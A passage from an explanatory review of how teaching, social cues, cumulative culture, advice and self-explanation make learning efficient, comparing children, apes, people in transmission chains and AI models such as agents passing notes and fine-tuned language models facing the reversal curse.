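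They tested the model on university students with a game in which teachers marked points inside or outside a hidden rectangle to help a learner guess where it was. After the researchers corrected for area, 87% of the points that teachers placed inside were in the corners, and 97% of those outside were in the band nearest the edge. Learners tended to draw a rectangle with two inside points in its corners when they were told that a teacher had chosen the points, but not when they had picked the points themselves.

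A teacher can show a learner a whole rectangle with just two points in opposite corners, if the learner knows that the teacher is helping. Two random points inside the rectangle span only a third of its width and height on average, and it takes 19 random points to span 90% of each. Teaching can therefore require far fewer examples, but this depends on the teacher and learner making the same assumptions about each other.

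### When teaching discourages exploration

A child who concludes that a toy does nothing beyond what they have already seen has little reason to explore it further. *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested this with 85 preschoolers and a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed reflection.

One group of children watched an adult say "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and make it squeak. A second group saw the same lesson, but the adult then said she had to stop and deal with something else. For a third group, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

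| Average per child | Taught | Lesson interrupted | Apparent accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing time (seconds) | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Different actions tried | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | not applicable |
| Other functions found (out of three) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The taught children tried fewer actions and found fewer of the other functions. The difference in playing time is less clear because children who saw the apparent accident stopped playing almost as early.

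The most informative comparison is with the interrupted lesson, where the adult gave the same signals as in the full lesson but the children explored more, presumably because she might have had more to show. In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing someone teach an adult. An adult may already know about the other functions, so a teacher has less reason to mention them. These results suggest that preschoolers think about what a teacher would have shown, and don't just respond to eye contact and tone of voice.

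The lesson hindered the children here because the adult had not shown them three of the toy's functions. If the toy had only squeaked, the same inference would have spared them a fruitless search. Teaching therefore reduces the data learners need when the teacher is thorough, but can keep them from discovering whatever the teacher leaves out.

### Gaze and pointing in word learning

A speaker's gaze can help a child work out what a new word means. Suppose a child first hears a word with four objects in view, and each of the three wrong objects has a 50% chance of being present each time the child hears the word again. After five more uses, there is still a 9% chance that at least one wrong object has been present every time. A child who can tell which object the speaker is looking at could choose correctly after the first use.

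Children use more than gaze direction to learn words. The review *Social cognition* reports that babies remember a name when they recognise that an adult is deliberately naming something for them. In an experiment that Csibra and Gergely describe, a woman looked and pointed behind a barrier and said "A spoon!" Thirteen-month-olds expected to find a spoon there, but they didn't connect the word with the pointing when someone else said it.

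A child can start joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing together. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes research by the psychologist Chen Yu, who records what parents and toddlers look at. Yu noticed in recordings of his own children that they often couldn't see what he was pointing at. In a later study of parents and toddlers reading picture books, the toddlers' pointing did more than their parents' to reduce uncertainty about what words meant. A parent who names whatever the child has pointed at is answering a question, so this way of learning combines teaching with active exploration.

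### Models that learn words from children's recordings

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's head camera to see how far a learner can get without special social abilities. The network learned by comparing images with the words spoken at the time, and had no built-in ability to follow gaze. It still learned to match some words with objects, so a learner can pick up some word meanings just from which words and objects tend to appear together.

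Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) set a harder challenge in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. The contrastive model learns which images and words belong together, while the generative model learns to produce the words for an image. The researchers then tested the models on nouns, adjectives and grammar with more than 3,700 questions, using only words from the training recordings. They also trained the same kinds of model on similar amounts of other material.

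| Training material (guessing would score 50%) | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Pictures with captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| The same, half the captions mismatched | 64.6% | 55.3% |
| The same, three quarters mismatched | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| The same, all mismatched | 48.8% | 49.4% |

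Lin and colleagues attribute the low scores to how rarely the speech describes what is on camera. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured this match at 0.01 for the children's video and 0.92 for the captioned pictures. Mismatching the captions lowered the scores, so the match matters. But the contrastive model still scored 61% with only a quarter of the captions correctly matched. Either the children's recordings contain far fewer useful pairs than that, or something else about them also makes learning difficult. The utterances in the recordings, for example, average only five words, half as many as the captions.

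The failure was mainly in connecting words with images. Before the researchers combined it with vision, the contrastive model's language component scored 72% on written tests of grammar and meaning, where guessing would again give 50%. Aw and colleagues' model also learned a good deal about objects and motion from similar children's video, but it didn't have to learn any words.

These results are consistent with the idea that models need social cues, but they don't test it. Lin and colleagues list five possible remedies but didn't try any of them: social cues, better attention to the relevant part of a scene, a longer memory, learning from actions, and training methods that tolerate mismatched words. The models may also have had less social information than the child did, because a transcript doesn't preserve tone of voice and a head camera doesn't record exactly where the eyes are looking.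 To isolate the effect of social cues, researchers would have to train the same network on the same recordings with and without information about gaze and pointing.

Better-matched data can also help without changing the learner. *BabyVLM* (Wang, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on artificial child-like data did better on tests inspired by infant learning than models trained on a similar amount of real recordings from children. Someone who writes a caption chooses words to fit the picture, much as a parent does when naming what a child is looking at, so curated data may give a model some of the benefit of a teacher. Children learn with much less of this help, since most of the speech they hear doesn't describe what is in front of them.

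### Copying actions and inferring goals in machines

Machines can also learn by imitation. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation. This works well while the machine stays in situations like those demonstrated. But if it has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one (0.99^100). After a mistake, it may be in a position that the demonstrator never faced, with no example of how to recover.

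A machine that infers the goal can instead reach it in its own way. It could light a lamp with a gripper after seeing a person use a hand, or go around a chair that wasn't there in the demonstration. But it has to be able to plan, and it may infer the wrong goal or leave out a step that mattered. In the original head-touch study, every baby used a hand to light the lamp, including those who also copied the head touch. The babies who did both had evidently learned the goal as well as the unusual way of achieving it.

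AI models still find it hard to infer goals from ordinary video. Lin and colleagues cite WAGIBench, a 2026 benchmark in which even leading models couldn't reliably tell what a person wearing a camera was trying to do. Gaze may be part of the difficulty, since the models Li and colleagues tested were poor at judging what other people can see. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) describes models' understanding of gaze as largely unexplored. A home robot that learned by watching people would need to understand both their goals and their gaze.

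Some researchers have tried to build the learner's side of teaching into machines. *Ostensive-Cue Sensitive Learning and Exclusive Evaluation of Policies* proposes a robot that uses signals such as eye contact to tell when a person is teaching it, because learning at the wrong moments slows it down. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach text patterns by giving examples of strings that do and don't match. The examples people gave came in meaningful clusters, unlike a random sample, and the researchers showed in principle that a learning program could use this. Standard language-model training does not account for whether the writer is trying to teach. The model learns to predict a sentence from a textbook the same way as one from an advertisement, even though the textbook's author chose the examples to help a learner.

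## Cumulative cultural learning

A textbook also passes on discoveries that its author didn't make. Researchers call such knowledge cumulative culture when people have improved it over generations beyond what one person could have invented. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares the process to a ratchet, which turns forwards but can't slip back. People copy each improvement faithfully enough to keep it, and the next improvement builds on it.

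The ratchet depends on faithful copying as much as on invention. Suppose that solving a problem takes 20 separate discoveries, and that each person has time to make five. Let f be the share of discoveries that survives each handover. After n generations, the latest person has

5(1 + f + f² + … + f^(n−1))

discoveries. If they all survive, the fourth person has all 20. If 80% survive, it takes eight people. If only half survive, the total never reaches ten, however many people take part.

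Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, think that much of what looks like individual cleverness is inherited knowledge. *Through Time and Across Traits* calls this the cultural-niche hypothesis. On this view, the key human adaptation is faithful social learning, which lets a population build up local knowledge that nobody could invent alone.

Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong, so over-imitation is especially useful in this case.

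If Boyd, Richerson and Henrich are right, efficient human learning depends on what other people pass on as well as on the learner's own mind. A child can learn the manioc recipe in an afternoon without repeating the mistakes that many people made in working it out. But the child also has to be good at learning from others, since apes grow up around experienced adults too and haven't built up anything like human technology.

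### Young children compared with apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether people have special social skills for cultural learning or are just more intelligent than apes in general. If the skills are special, children who haven't started school should be about as good as apes at physical tasks but better at social ones.

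The researchers tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Each took the same 16 tasks, a few of which appear below.

| Correct (percent) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Keeping track of a hidden reward | 79 | 64 | 60 |
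| Getting a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **Social tasks, average** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using someone's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Understanding what someone tried to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The averages match the prediction well, but a third of the social average is based on learning from demonstrations, a task with only three trials. Without it, the children's social average would be about 69% and the chimpanzees' 49%, which would roughly halve the gap. The physical averages are similar, but scores on individual tasks differ. Children did better on three of the four tasks about causes, while chimpanzees did far better on the fourth, which involved using a stick. Herrmann and colleagues accept that people may have a more general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

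*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) argues that such comparisons of apes and children can't show an evolved difference because the two groups differ in too many other ways. The apes faced the experimenter through a barrier and were older than the children, and most had grown up in institutions with little experience of human gestures. In an earlier study of pointing, the two apes raised by people did about as well as the children.

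*Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes a related complaint by the primatologist Christophe Boesch. He thought researchers applied a double standard by demanding proof that apes learn their customs through imitation or teaching while assuming that people do.

The barrier can't easily explain the results, since the same chimpanzees did as well as the children on physical tasks. The objection about upbringing is stronger. By age two and a half, children have spent thousands of hours with adults who point things out and show them what to do. If that experience explains the children's scores, then they have partly learned how to learn from others, and even more of this ingredient comes from what other people provide.

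### Players who leave advice for the next player

Researchers can observe the ratchet effect in a transmission chain, in which each person passes something on to the next. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 80 adults in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games, with two lives per game, and had to work out the rules. They then wrote a message for the next player, who could edit it before passing it on. Each player's bonus depended partly on how well the next player did.

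The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation completed about 1.5 more levels than the one before, so the eighth completed about ten or eleven more than the first. Later players also needed fewer key presses to complete a level.

The researchers compared the chains with people who played the games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average lone player, after about the same total number of lives. Each chain had eight players with two lives each, or 16 lives in total, so the inherited advice let the last player do about as well with two lives as a lone player did with 16.

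The comparison is rough because lone players restarted from the last level they had reached, while every new player in a chain began at the first. The chains also didn't go beyond what one person could learn with enough time, as they would have to for culture to be cumulative in the full sense. They show how a series of people who each have a short time to learn can keep up with one person who has a long time.

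The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Early players mostly explained what to avoid and how the game worked, and later ones added more general strategies. Players who did well made more changes to the message. When someone played badly, the advice often survived anyway, and performance recovered quickly with the next player. The experiment made this easier by putting the old message in each player's text box, so anyone who changed nothing passed on everything. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge might not accumulate in the same way if players wrote their messages from scratch.

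In a later experiment, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025, *Language and Experience*) had 40 people learn similar games by themselves and another 40 learn with a single written message of advice from an earlier player. The advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed by 44%, from 4 to 2.25. It helped most when a game had obscure rules or many dangers, and least when success depended on quick reactions. About one message in nine contained a mistake. One player who had been warned that harmless green blocks were dangerous avoided them for the first three rounds, while others touched them about five times.

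### Language models as cultural technologies

Language models acquire far more of other people's knowledge than any child does, because their training text records what many generations learned. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) conclude that these models are best thought of as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, rather than as intelligent agents. Gopnik has since developed this view with the political scientist Henry Farrell and others.

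Yiu and colleagues distinguish imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with the world. Culture needs both, and they think language models are excellent at imitation but can't reliably innovate.

Their early evidence came from a test of tool use. In one problem, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid is the object most obviously associated with coffee, but the pot would protect the person's hands. The researchers also asked which object went best with the usual tool (here, the sleeve), which tests only familiar associations.

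| Correct (percent) | 42 children aged 3 to 7 | 30 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the object that goes with the usual tool | 88 | 85 |
| Choosing an object that would do the job | 85 | 96 |

Five language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude, were almost as good as people at the associations but much worse at finding a substitute. The models tended to choose the coffee lid as the substitute.

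This shows a weakness in those models, but not necessarily a limit on what anyone can learn from text. Nobody in the experiment had to discover anything by handling the objects, and someone who had only read about pots, heat and hands could work out the answer. Yiu and colleagues also cited language models' failures with blicket detectors, but GPT-5 has since done well on that task.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) describes a harder test. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules and made-up names, so that models couldn't recall the answers from their training. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, and pressing the wrong things after the first button ends the game. The model isn't told the rules or even the goal, but it can see a score from 0 to 5.

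OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.2 points when it played a world once with no information. When it played eight times and kept its full history, it averaged 4.6 over the last four lives and reached the goal in 82% of them. The starting position changed each time, so it couldn't just repeat a successful sequence of moves and must have learned something about the rules by acting and seeing what happened. This is good evidence against the strong claim that language models can only transmit what people already know, although the worlds are small and their designer knew the answers. The four weakest models reached the goal in only 10% to 27% of their later lives.

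Open problems in mathematics test a different part of the thesis. An AI system that proves a previously unproved theorem can't have copied the proof from its training text. But checking a proof doesn't require observing the outside world, so even an important new theorem doesn't show that a system can make discoveries about nature. For scientific results, it also matters how much of the work people did. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) noted that in earlier cases it was mainly people who interpreted a model's output and turned it into knowledge they could pass on.

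Gopnik (2026) still sees a fundamental difference between children and AI, and makes her case in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* through three stories, about a golem, a digital child and a pot of stone soup. In the stone soup folk tale, a traveller claims to make soup from a stone, but the villagers supply everything that gives it flavour. Language models similarly get most of their knowledge from people. The comparison works less well as a limit on what they can do with that knowledge, since GPT-6 Astra found rules that people had not supplied.

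### Whether AI agents build on one another's knowledge

To have a cumulative culture of their own, AI agents would also need to pass on what they discover. Colas and colleagues tested whether agents could do this, using a program that represents a game's possible rules explicitly and uses a language model to write and interpret advice. Ten agents played each game in turn, with two lives each, and passed advice to the next agent. Performance improved from the first agent to later ones in all eight games that the first hadn't mastered, though in two of them later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones. The program's advice also helped people at least as much as advice from other people did.

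An agent that relied only on a language model, Llama 3.1 from 2024, never completed more than one level of any game, so it had little to pass on. Newer models have more to pass on. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents with limited lifespans gather food, reproduce and write texts that remain after they die. Later agents built on earlier texts, divided up work and tried to set up forms of government. But another language model interpreted much of this behaviour, and the agents' training text already described human institutions, so it is hard to know how much they invented.

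*GlossoGen* (2026) provides clearer evidence of transmission. Groups of agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including weaker models that couldn't have invented them alone. Transmission is an important part of cumulative culture, but cumulative culture also requires learners to improve what they inherit.

Liu measured accumulation directly by adapting Tessler and colleagues' experiment. Eight agents in a chain each played one life and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. Liu compared the last four agents with the last four lives of a single agent that kept its whole history.

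| Average score (0 to 5) | No information | Chain with notes | One agent with full history | Lives one agent needed to match the eighth in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 3.0 |

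All six models accumulated some knowledge, but the chains learned more slowly than single agents. For most models, a chain of eight generations learned about as much as a single agent did in four lives. The notes had enough room for the rules, because Liu had written a complete set for every world within the same length limit, and every model scored at least 4.6 when given those rules.

To find out where the knowledge was lost, Liu changed what the agents could read. The figures below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where its chain lost the most.

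| What the agents could read | Average score |
|---|---|
| Each writer sees only the last note and its own life | 1.65 |
| Each writer sees the record of every earlier life, but still leaves 300 characters | 3.47 |
| Each new player gets the full record | 4.29 |
| One agent plays all eight lives | 4.24 |

A new agent given the full record did as well as one that had lived through it, so changing agents did not itself reduce performance. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Some rules become clear only by comparing several lives. An agent that has seen only one may leave out observations without realising they matter, and the next agent can't recover them. Choosing the worst ten worlds exaggerates the effect, but across all 56, giving the summary writers the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

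These chains preserved facts fairly faithfully but discovered too few new ones for the ratchet to work. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. When a note lacked a fact, the next note included it only 14% of the time.

People in Tessler and colleagues' chains kept up with lone players, which might suggest that people are better at passing on partial knowledge. But they had two lives each and could write longer messages. On the ten difficult worlds, letting GPT-6.1 Sol write up to 1,500 characters raised its score from 1.65 to 3.83, so the length limit may explain much of the difference. Asking it to revise the old note, as people had done, raised the score only to 1.98. Liu didn't test people on these worlds and hasn't released the code that would let others do so.

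## Learning from explanations and verbal instructions

A single sentence can replace several experiments. In the puzzle with 12 hypotheses about which two of four objects were blickets and how they worked, a learner could need up to four tests. If someone who knows the answer says "A and C, and the machine needs both", a learner who understands and trusts that sentence needs no tests.

Instructions on what to do may be enough for people to perform a task they have never tried. People can apply an explanation of why something happens to cases the speaker never mentioned. They can also learn by explaining something to themselves, without being told anything new.

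### Following an instruction

Rapid instructed task learning is people's ability to do a new task as soon as they have read or heard how. Michael Cole and colleagues built 64 tasks by combining 12 simple rules. One task might be to judge whether two words both name something sweet, then press a button with the left index finger if they do. Participants practised only four of the tasks, and could usually do the others from the instructions alone. This is another example of compositionality, because participants already understood each rule and only had to learn which ones to combine.

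In 2024, Reidar Riveland and Alexandre Pouget reproduced part of this ability in a neural network. They trained it on about 50 simple laboratory tasks, with instructions that a pretrained language model had turned into numbers. The best version averaged 83% correct on tasks it had never practised. However, the new tasks were closely related to the trained ones, and the network relied on what the language model had already learned.

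Older reinforcement learning systems that followed verbal instructions learned to connect words with actions over thousands of attempts, and couldn't use an unfamiliar message they had seen only once. Colas and colleagues left such systems out of their video game experiment for this reason.

### Weighing advice against experience

Advice can be incomplete or wrong, so a learner has to weigh it against what actually happens. The program that Colas and colleagues built does this with Bayes' rule. If T is a theory of how the game works, E is the player's experience and L is the advice, then

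P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) P(L | T) P(T).

Each theory is a short program that specifies what every coloured object does, what happens when two objects collide, and how the player wins or loses. Even with only five kinds of object, there are more than 10²⁰ possible theories, so the learner keeps a set of 20 and improves them by changing one rule at a time.

The learner judges a theory against experience by running it as a game and checking how often it produces the events that occurred. It judges the theory against the advice by describing the theory to a language model and calculating how likely someone who believed it would be to write that exact message. This resembles inverse planning, except that the observed behaviour is a piece of writing. The learner also uses the language model to generate rules that would fit the message, and these guide its search.

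Suppose a player thinks one unfamiliar object in four is deadly, then reads "avoid green". Suppose also that 60% of people who believe green is deadly would write this, compared with 5% of people who believe it is harmless. The probability that green is deadly rises to

(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 0.8.

If touching a deadly object always kills, surviving a single touch would lower this estimate to 0. But a player who trusts the warning won't touch anything green, so the estimate stays at 80% even if the warning was wrong. This happened to the player who avoided harmless green blocks.

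Good advice helped the program about as much as it helped people. It cut the median number of attempts the program needed from 2.5 to 1.25. In four games, people and programs warned about dangers died 37% to 67% less often. In a game that required combining objects to make tools, those told about the combinations found them 43% to 83% faster.

People could also use advice that the program had trouble interpreting, such as analogies ("orange is like terminator") and suggestions about how to approach the game. The program learned more from another copy's advice, which covered only the game's rules, than from people's advice. This was true even when the copy based its advice on watching people play, so the difference probably came more from the style of the messages than from what their writers knew.

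The agent that relied only on a language model could also read the advice, but the advice didn't make it learn significantly faster. It solved the first level in only three of the ten games. Understanding advice isn't enough if the learner can't turn it into a plan, though newer language models plan much better than this one from 2024. The program also had a large advantage over both people and the language model. Its theories were written in the language that defined the games, so the correct theory was always among those it could consider.

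### Explaining to oneself

In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues asked eight college students to talk through worked examples from a physics textbook. The four who later solved more problems had produced an average of 15.3 explanations per example, compared with 2.8 for the others. The difference might have meant only that better students explain more.

In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested the effect of asking students to explain what they read. Twenty-four eighth-graders read 101 sentences about blood circulation. Fourteen explained each sentence to themselves after reading it, and the other ten read the text twice. One student read that a wall called the septum divides the heart, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. The student concluded that the septum stops the blood from getting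 "mixed up", which those sentences didn't say.

| | Asked to explain | Read the text twice |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on all questions (percentage points) | 32 | 22 |
| Gain on the harder questions (percentage points) | 22.6 | 12.5 |
| Average study time | 2 h 5 min | 1 h 6 min |

The pupils who explained learned more from the same text, but they spent almost twice as long on it. They gained about 15 points per hour of study, compared with 20 for the others. Explaining therefore made learning more efficient in data but not in time, and some of the benefit may have come from the extra hour. The researchers also stopped the explaining group at 22 places to ask what a part of the system was for, which may have prepared them for test questions about the purposes of those parts.

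Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, avoided the problem of unequal time. They showed 150 adults eight robots of two types, "glorps" and "drents", for 50 seconds each. Half of the participants typed an explanation of why each robot might belong to its type, and the others typed a description of it. Body shape was an obvious clue, but it fitted only six of the eight robots. A subtler rule, that glorps had pointed feet and drents had flat ones, fitted all eight.

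| Difference that participants reported | Explained (75 people) | Described (75 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Feet (fits all eight robots) | 26 | 6 |
| Body shape (fits six of eight) | 14 | 40 |
| Something else | 35 | 29 |

Closer attention to the feet can't account for this, because the people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained. The request to explain may instead have revealed that there was a rule to find. In a second experiment, Williams and Lombrozo told everyone in advance that they would have to classify new robots. Of the people who explained, 40% found the rule about feet, compared with 13% of those who only thought aloud.

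Explaining thus seems to work like an inductive bias towards patterns that cover every case. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* reports that explaining also helps people think of the right hypothesis. A longer list of hypotheses had a similar effect on the language models in GX-Chen and colleagues' blicket game.

Studies of children have found similar benefits. In 2014 Cristine Legare and Tania Lombrozo had three- to six-year-olds either explain a mechanical toy or just observe it. The children who explained it understood better how it worked. They were no better at remembering details such as colour, and in the younger children explaining could make memory for such details worse. Similarly, the adults who had described robots remembered most of the robots better than those who had explained them.

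A bias towards broad patterns hurts learning when no broad pattern exists. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found that explaining led people to overgeneralise and made categories with exceptions harder to learn. Someone learning English has to memorise "went" and "ran", and would waste time looking for a rule that covers them as well as "walked". *Eliciting explanations* (2016), a review of such research, describes a growing number of studies in which prompts to explain improved some aspects of learning and impaired others.

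### How thinking can add knowledge

In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo addresses the puzzle of how people can learn without receiving new information. She distinguishes the information a mind contains from the information it can readily use. A driver may know that today is Wednesday and that a certain car park is off limits on Wednesdays, yet still drive there because they haven't put the two facts together. Similarly, a number in Roman numerals contains all the information needed for long division, but the division is much easier after converting the number to ordinary digits.

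Explaining can also bring out knowledge that people don't know they have. Lombrozo gives the example of a child who looks inside their shoes before putting them on because the rest of the family does. When asked why, the child might guess that it's to check for spiders. The child was only copying the habit, but if the family does check for spiders, the child has worked out the real reason for it.

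Lombrozo argues that learners don't have time to work out every consequence of a new fact immediately and don't know which ones they will need, so it makes sense to work them out on demand. This kind of thinking uses computation to reduce the amount of data a learner needs. It can't supply facts that the learner has no basis for inferring, and it can produce false conclusions.

### Explanations as something to predict

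AI researchers have used explanations both in a model's input and in its training. In 2022 a team led by Andrew Lampinen added short explanations to the worked examples in language models' input. On a set of 40 difficult tasks, the explanations improved the largest model's answers but didn't help smaller models.

Another study from 2022, which Lombrozo describes, tested reinforcement learners on tasks about relations and causes. Learners that had to predict an explanation of the solution as well as the solution itself did better than both learners without explanations and learners that received the explanations as input. They relied less on easy but misleading features, much as the people who explained robots were less likely to settle for body shape. To produce an explanation, a learner had to represent whatever it referred to, but learners that received the explanation could ignore it.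 However, people wrote these explanations, so the learners had more information than someone who explains to themselves.

### Using a fact in context and learning it from training

A language model can learn from a sentence in its context (its input) or through fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on new examples. The same sentence can be much more useful in the context than in the training data.

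Researchers use made-up facts like "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." If this sentence is in the context, a model can usually answer both "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" and "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" The order of the two halves hardly matters because the model has access to the whole sentence as it answers.

Fine-tuning works differently. The model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so training on this sentence makes the film more probable after the name. Nothing in the sentence trains the model to produce the name after the film. When the question comes, the sentence is gone and only the changed weights remain. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

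P(name | film) = P(film | name) P(name) / P(film).

A learner whose probabilities were all consistent would learn a fact in both directions at once, but a network has no built-in mechanism that keeps its probabilities consistent. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the failure to learn the reverse direction the reversal curse. People have some of the same trouble, for example when reciting the alphabet backwards, but someone who has just learned who directed a film can normally name the director given the film and the film given the director.

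*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of learning on the same material. The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, and facts that couldn't have been in its original training data. One test used Berglund's dataset of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the model saw only sentences that put the name before the description. It then had to choose the right name for a description from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

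The model got almost every question right with the whole dataset in its context, but almost none after fine-tuning, which is much worse than guessing. The dataset also contained celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those. It had learned which names tend to follow descriptions instead of which name belonged to which description.

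The gap was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects, based on real ones but with invented words, so that "gruds are abmes" might stand for "dogs are mammals". Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals here. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have learned that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to connect eagles with birds. Putting the facts in context still worked better overall, including on simple deductions that combined two facts. But it helped very little when the model knew only something's larger category and had to infer the rest.

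### Writing out what follows from a fact

If a model can draw a conclusion from a fact in its context, developers can have it write the conclusion down and add it to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. They asked the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence separately, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also became "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave it the full set of documents and asked what followed from one document given the others.

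Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset nearly eliminated the reversal curse on the celebrities, and in many other tests it worked better than putting the original facts in context. It also improved the model's answers to rephrased versions of facts it had already trained on. Splitting documents into sentences before training often helped too.

This remedy has limits. The researchers tested reversals, among other things, and their instructions for rewriting single sentences had included examples of reversals. A developer who doesn't foresee how people will use a fact may not generate the right versions of it. The number of possible conclusions also grows quickly. The 2,200 short documents about animals and objects can form more than 2.4 million pairs, so a model can't work through every combination. The hardest inferences, about things with only one known category, remained difficult after the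 extra training.

The researchers tested only one main model, and they say that newer reasoning models need separate study. Other experiments show that learning from context isn't always better than fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes. When they used the same models and the same number of examples for both methods, fine-tuned models could generalise well to unfamiliar kinds of data.

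*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models (2026)* compares the two methods using formal languages, the rule-governed sets of strings that McCoy and Griffiths also used. When the test strings came from the same language as the training examples, most models learned better from fine-tuning than from examples in context. Models of different sizes and families performed about equally well after fine-tuning, but their performance varied widely when they learned from context.

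These results are compatible if the two methods suit different kinds of learning. Many strings from one language all show the same pattern, which fine-tuning can gradually build into the weights. A fact about a film director may appear in only one form, but the learner has to use it in another. Instructions and explanations are usually more like the fact about the director, because people say them once and expect the listener to work out how they apply.

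The difference matters for AI systems that have to keep learning. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) list following a caretaker's spoken instructions among the ways a toddler can learn to use a new toy, but argue that AI models learn essentially nothing after deployment. That is true of a model's weights, which normally stay fixed, but overstated for its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra did learn from its own history in Liu's text worlds, though it would lose what it had learned if someone deleted that history, whereas a child who hears how a toy works can still use the explanation a week later without a record of it.

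Developers can save notes and put them back into the context later, which avoids the reversal curse because the model reads the fact again each time. The difficulty is then choosing what to write down and finding it when it is relevant. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the model performed worse as they put more material into its context, so for their largest datasets they included only an eighth of the documents.

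### Whether written reasoning works like self-explanation

Language models often answer more accurately when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Lombrozo counts this as learning by thinking. In one of her examples, GPT-4 denies that 420 is 60% of 700, starts to explain, calculates that 60% of 700 is 420, and corrects itself.

One reason this works is that a model may have learned two connections separately but never seen them together. Suppose its training text shows that a village floods after 90% of heavy storms. Other text shows that the village school closes on 80% of days with a flood and 10% of days without one. Nothing mentions storms and the school together. If storms affect the school only by causing floods, a model that considers the flood first can calculate that the school closes after a storm with probability

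0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

A model that answers immediately might fall back on how often the school closes in general, which is only about 14% of days if floods occur on 5% of days. Lombrozo cites research by Ben Prystawski and colleagues, who found both mathematically and in experiments that reasoning step by step has an advantage over answering immediately when the training data consist of overlapping groups of closely related facts.

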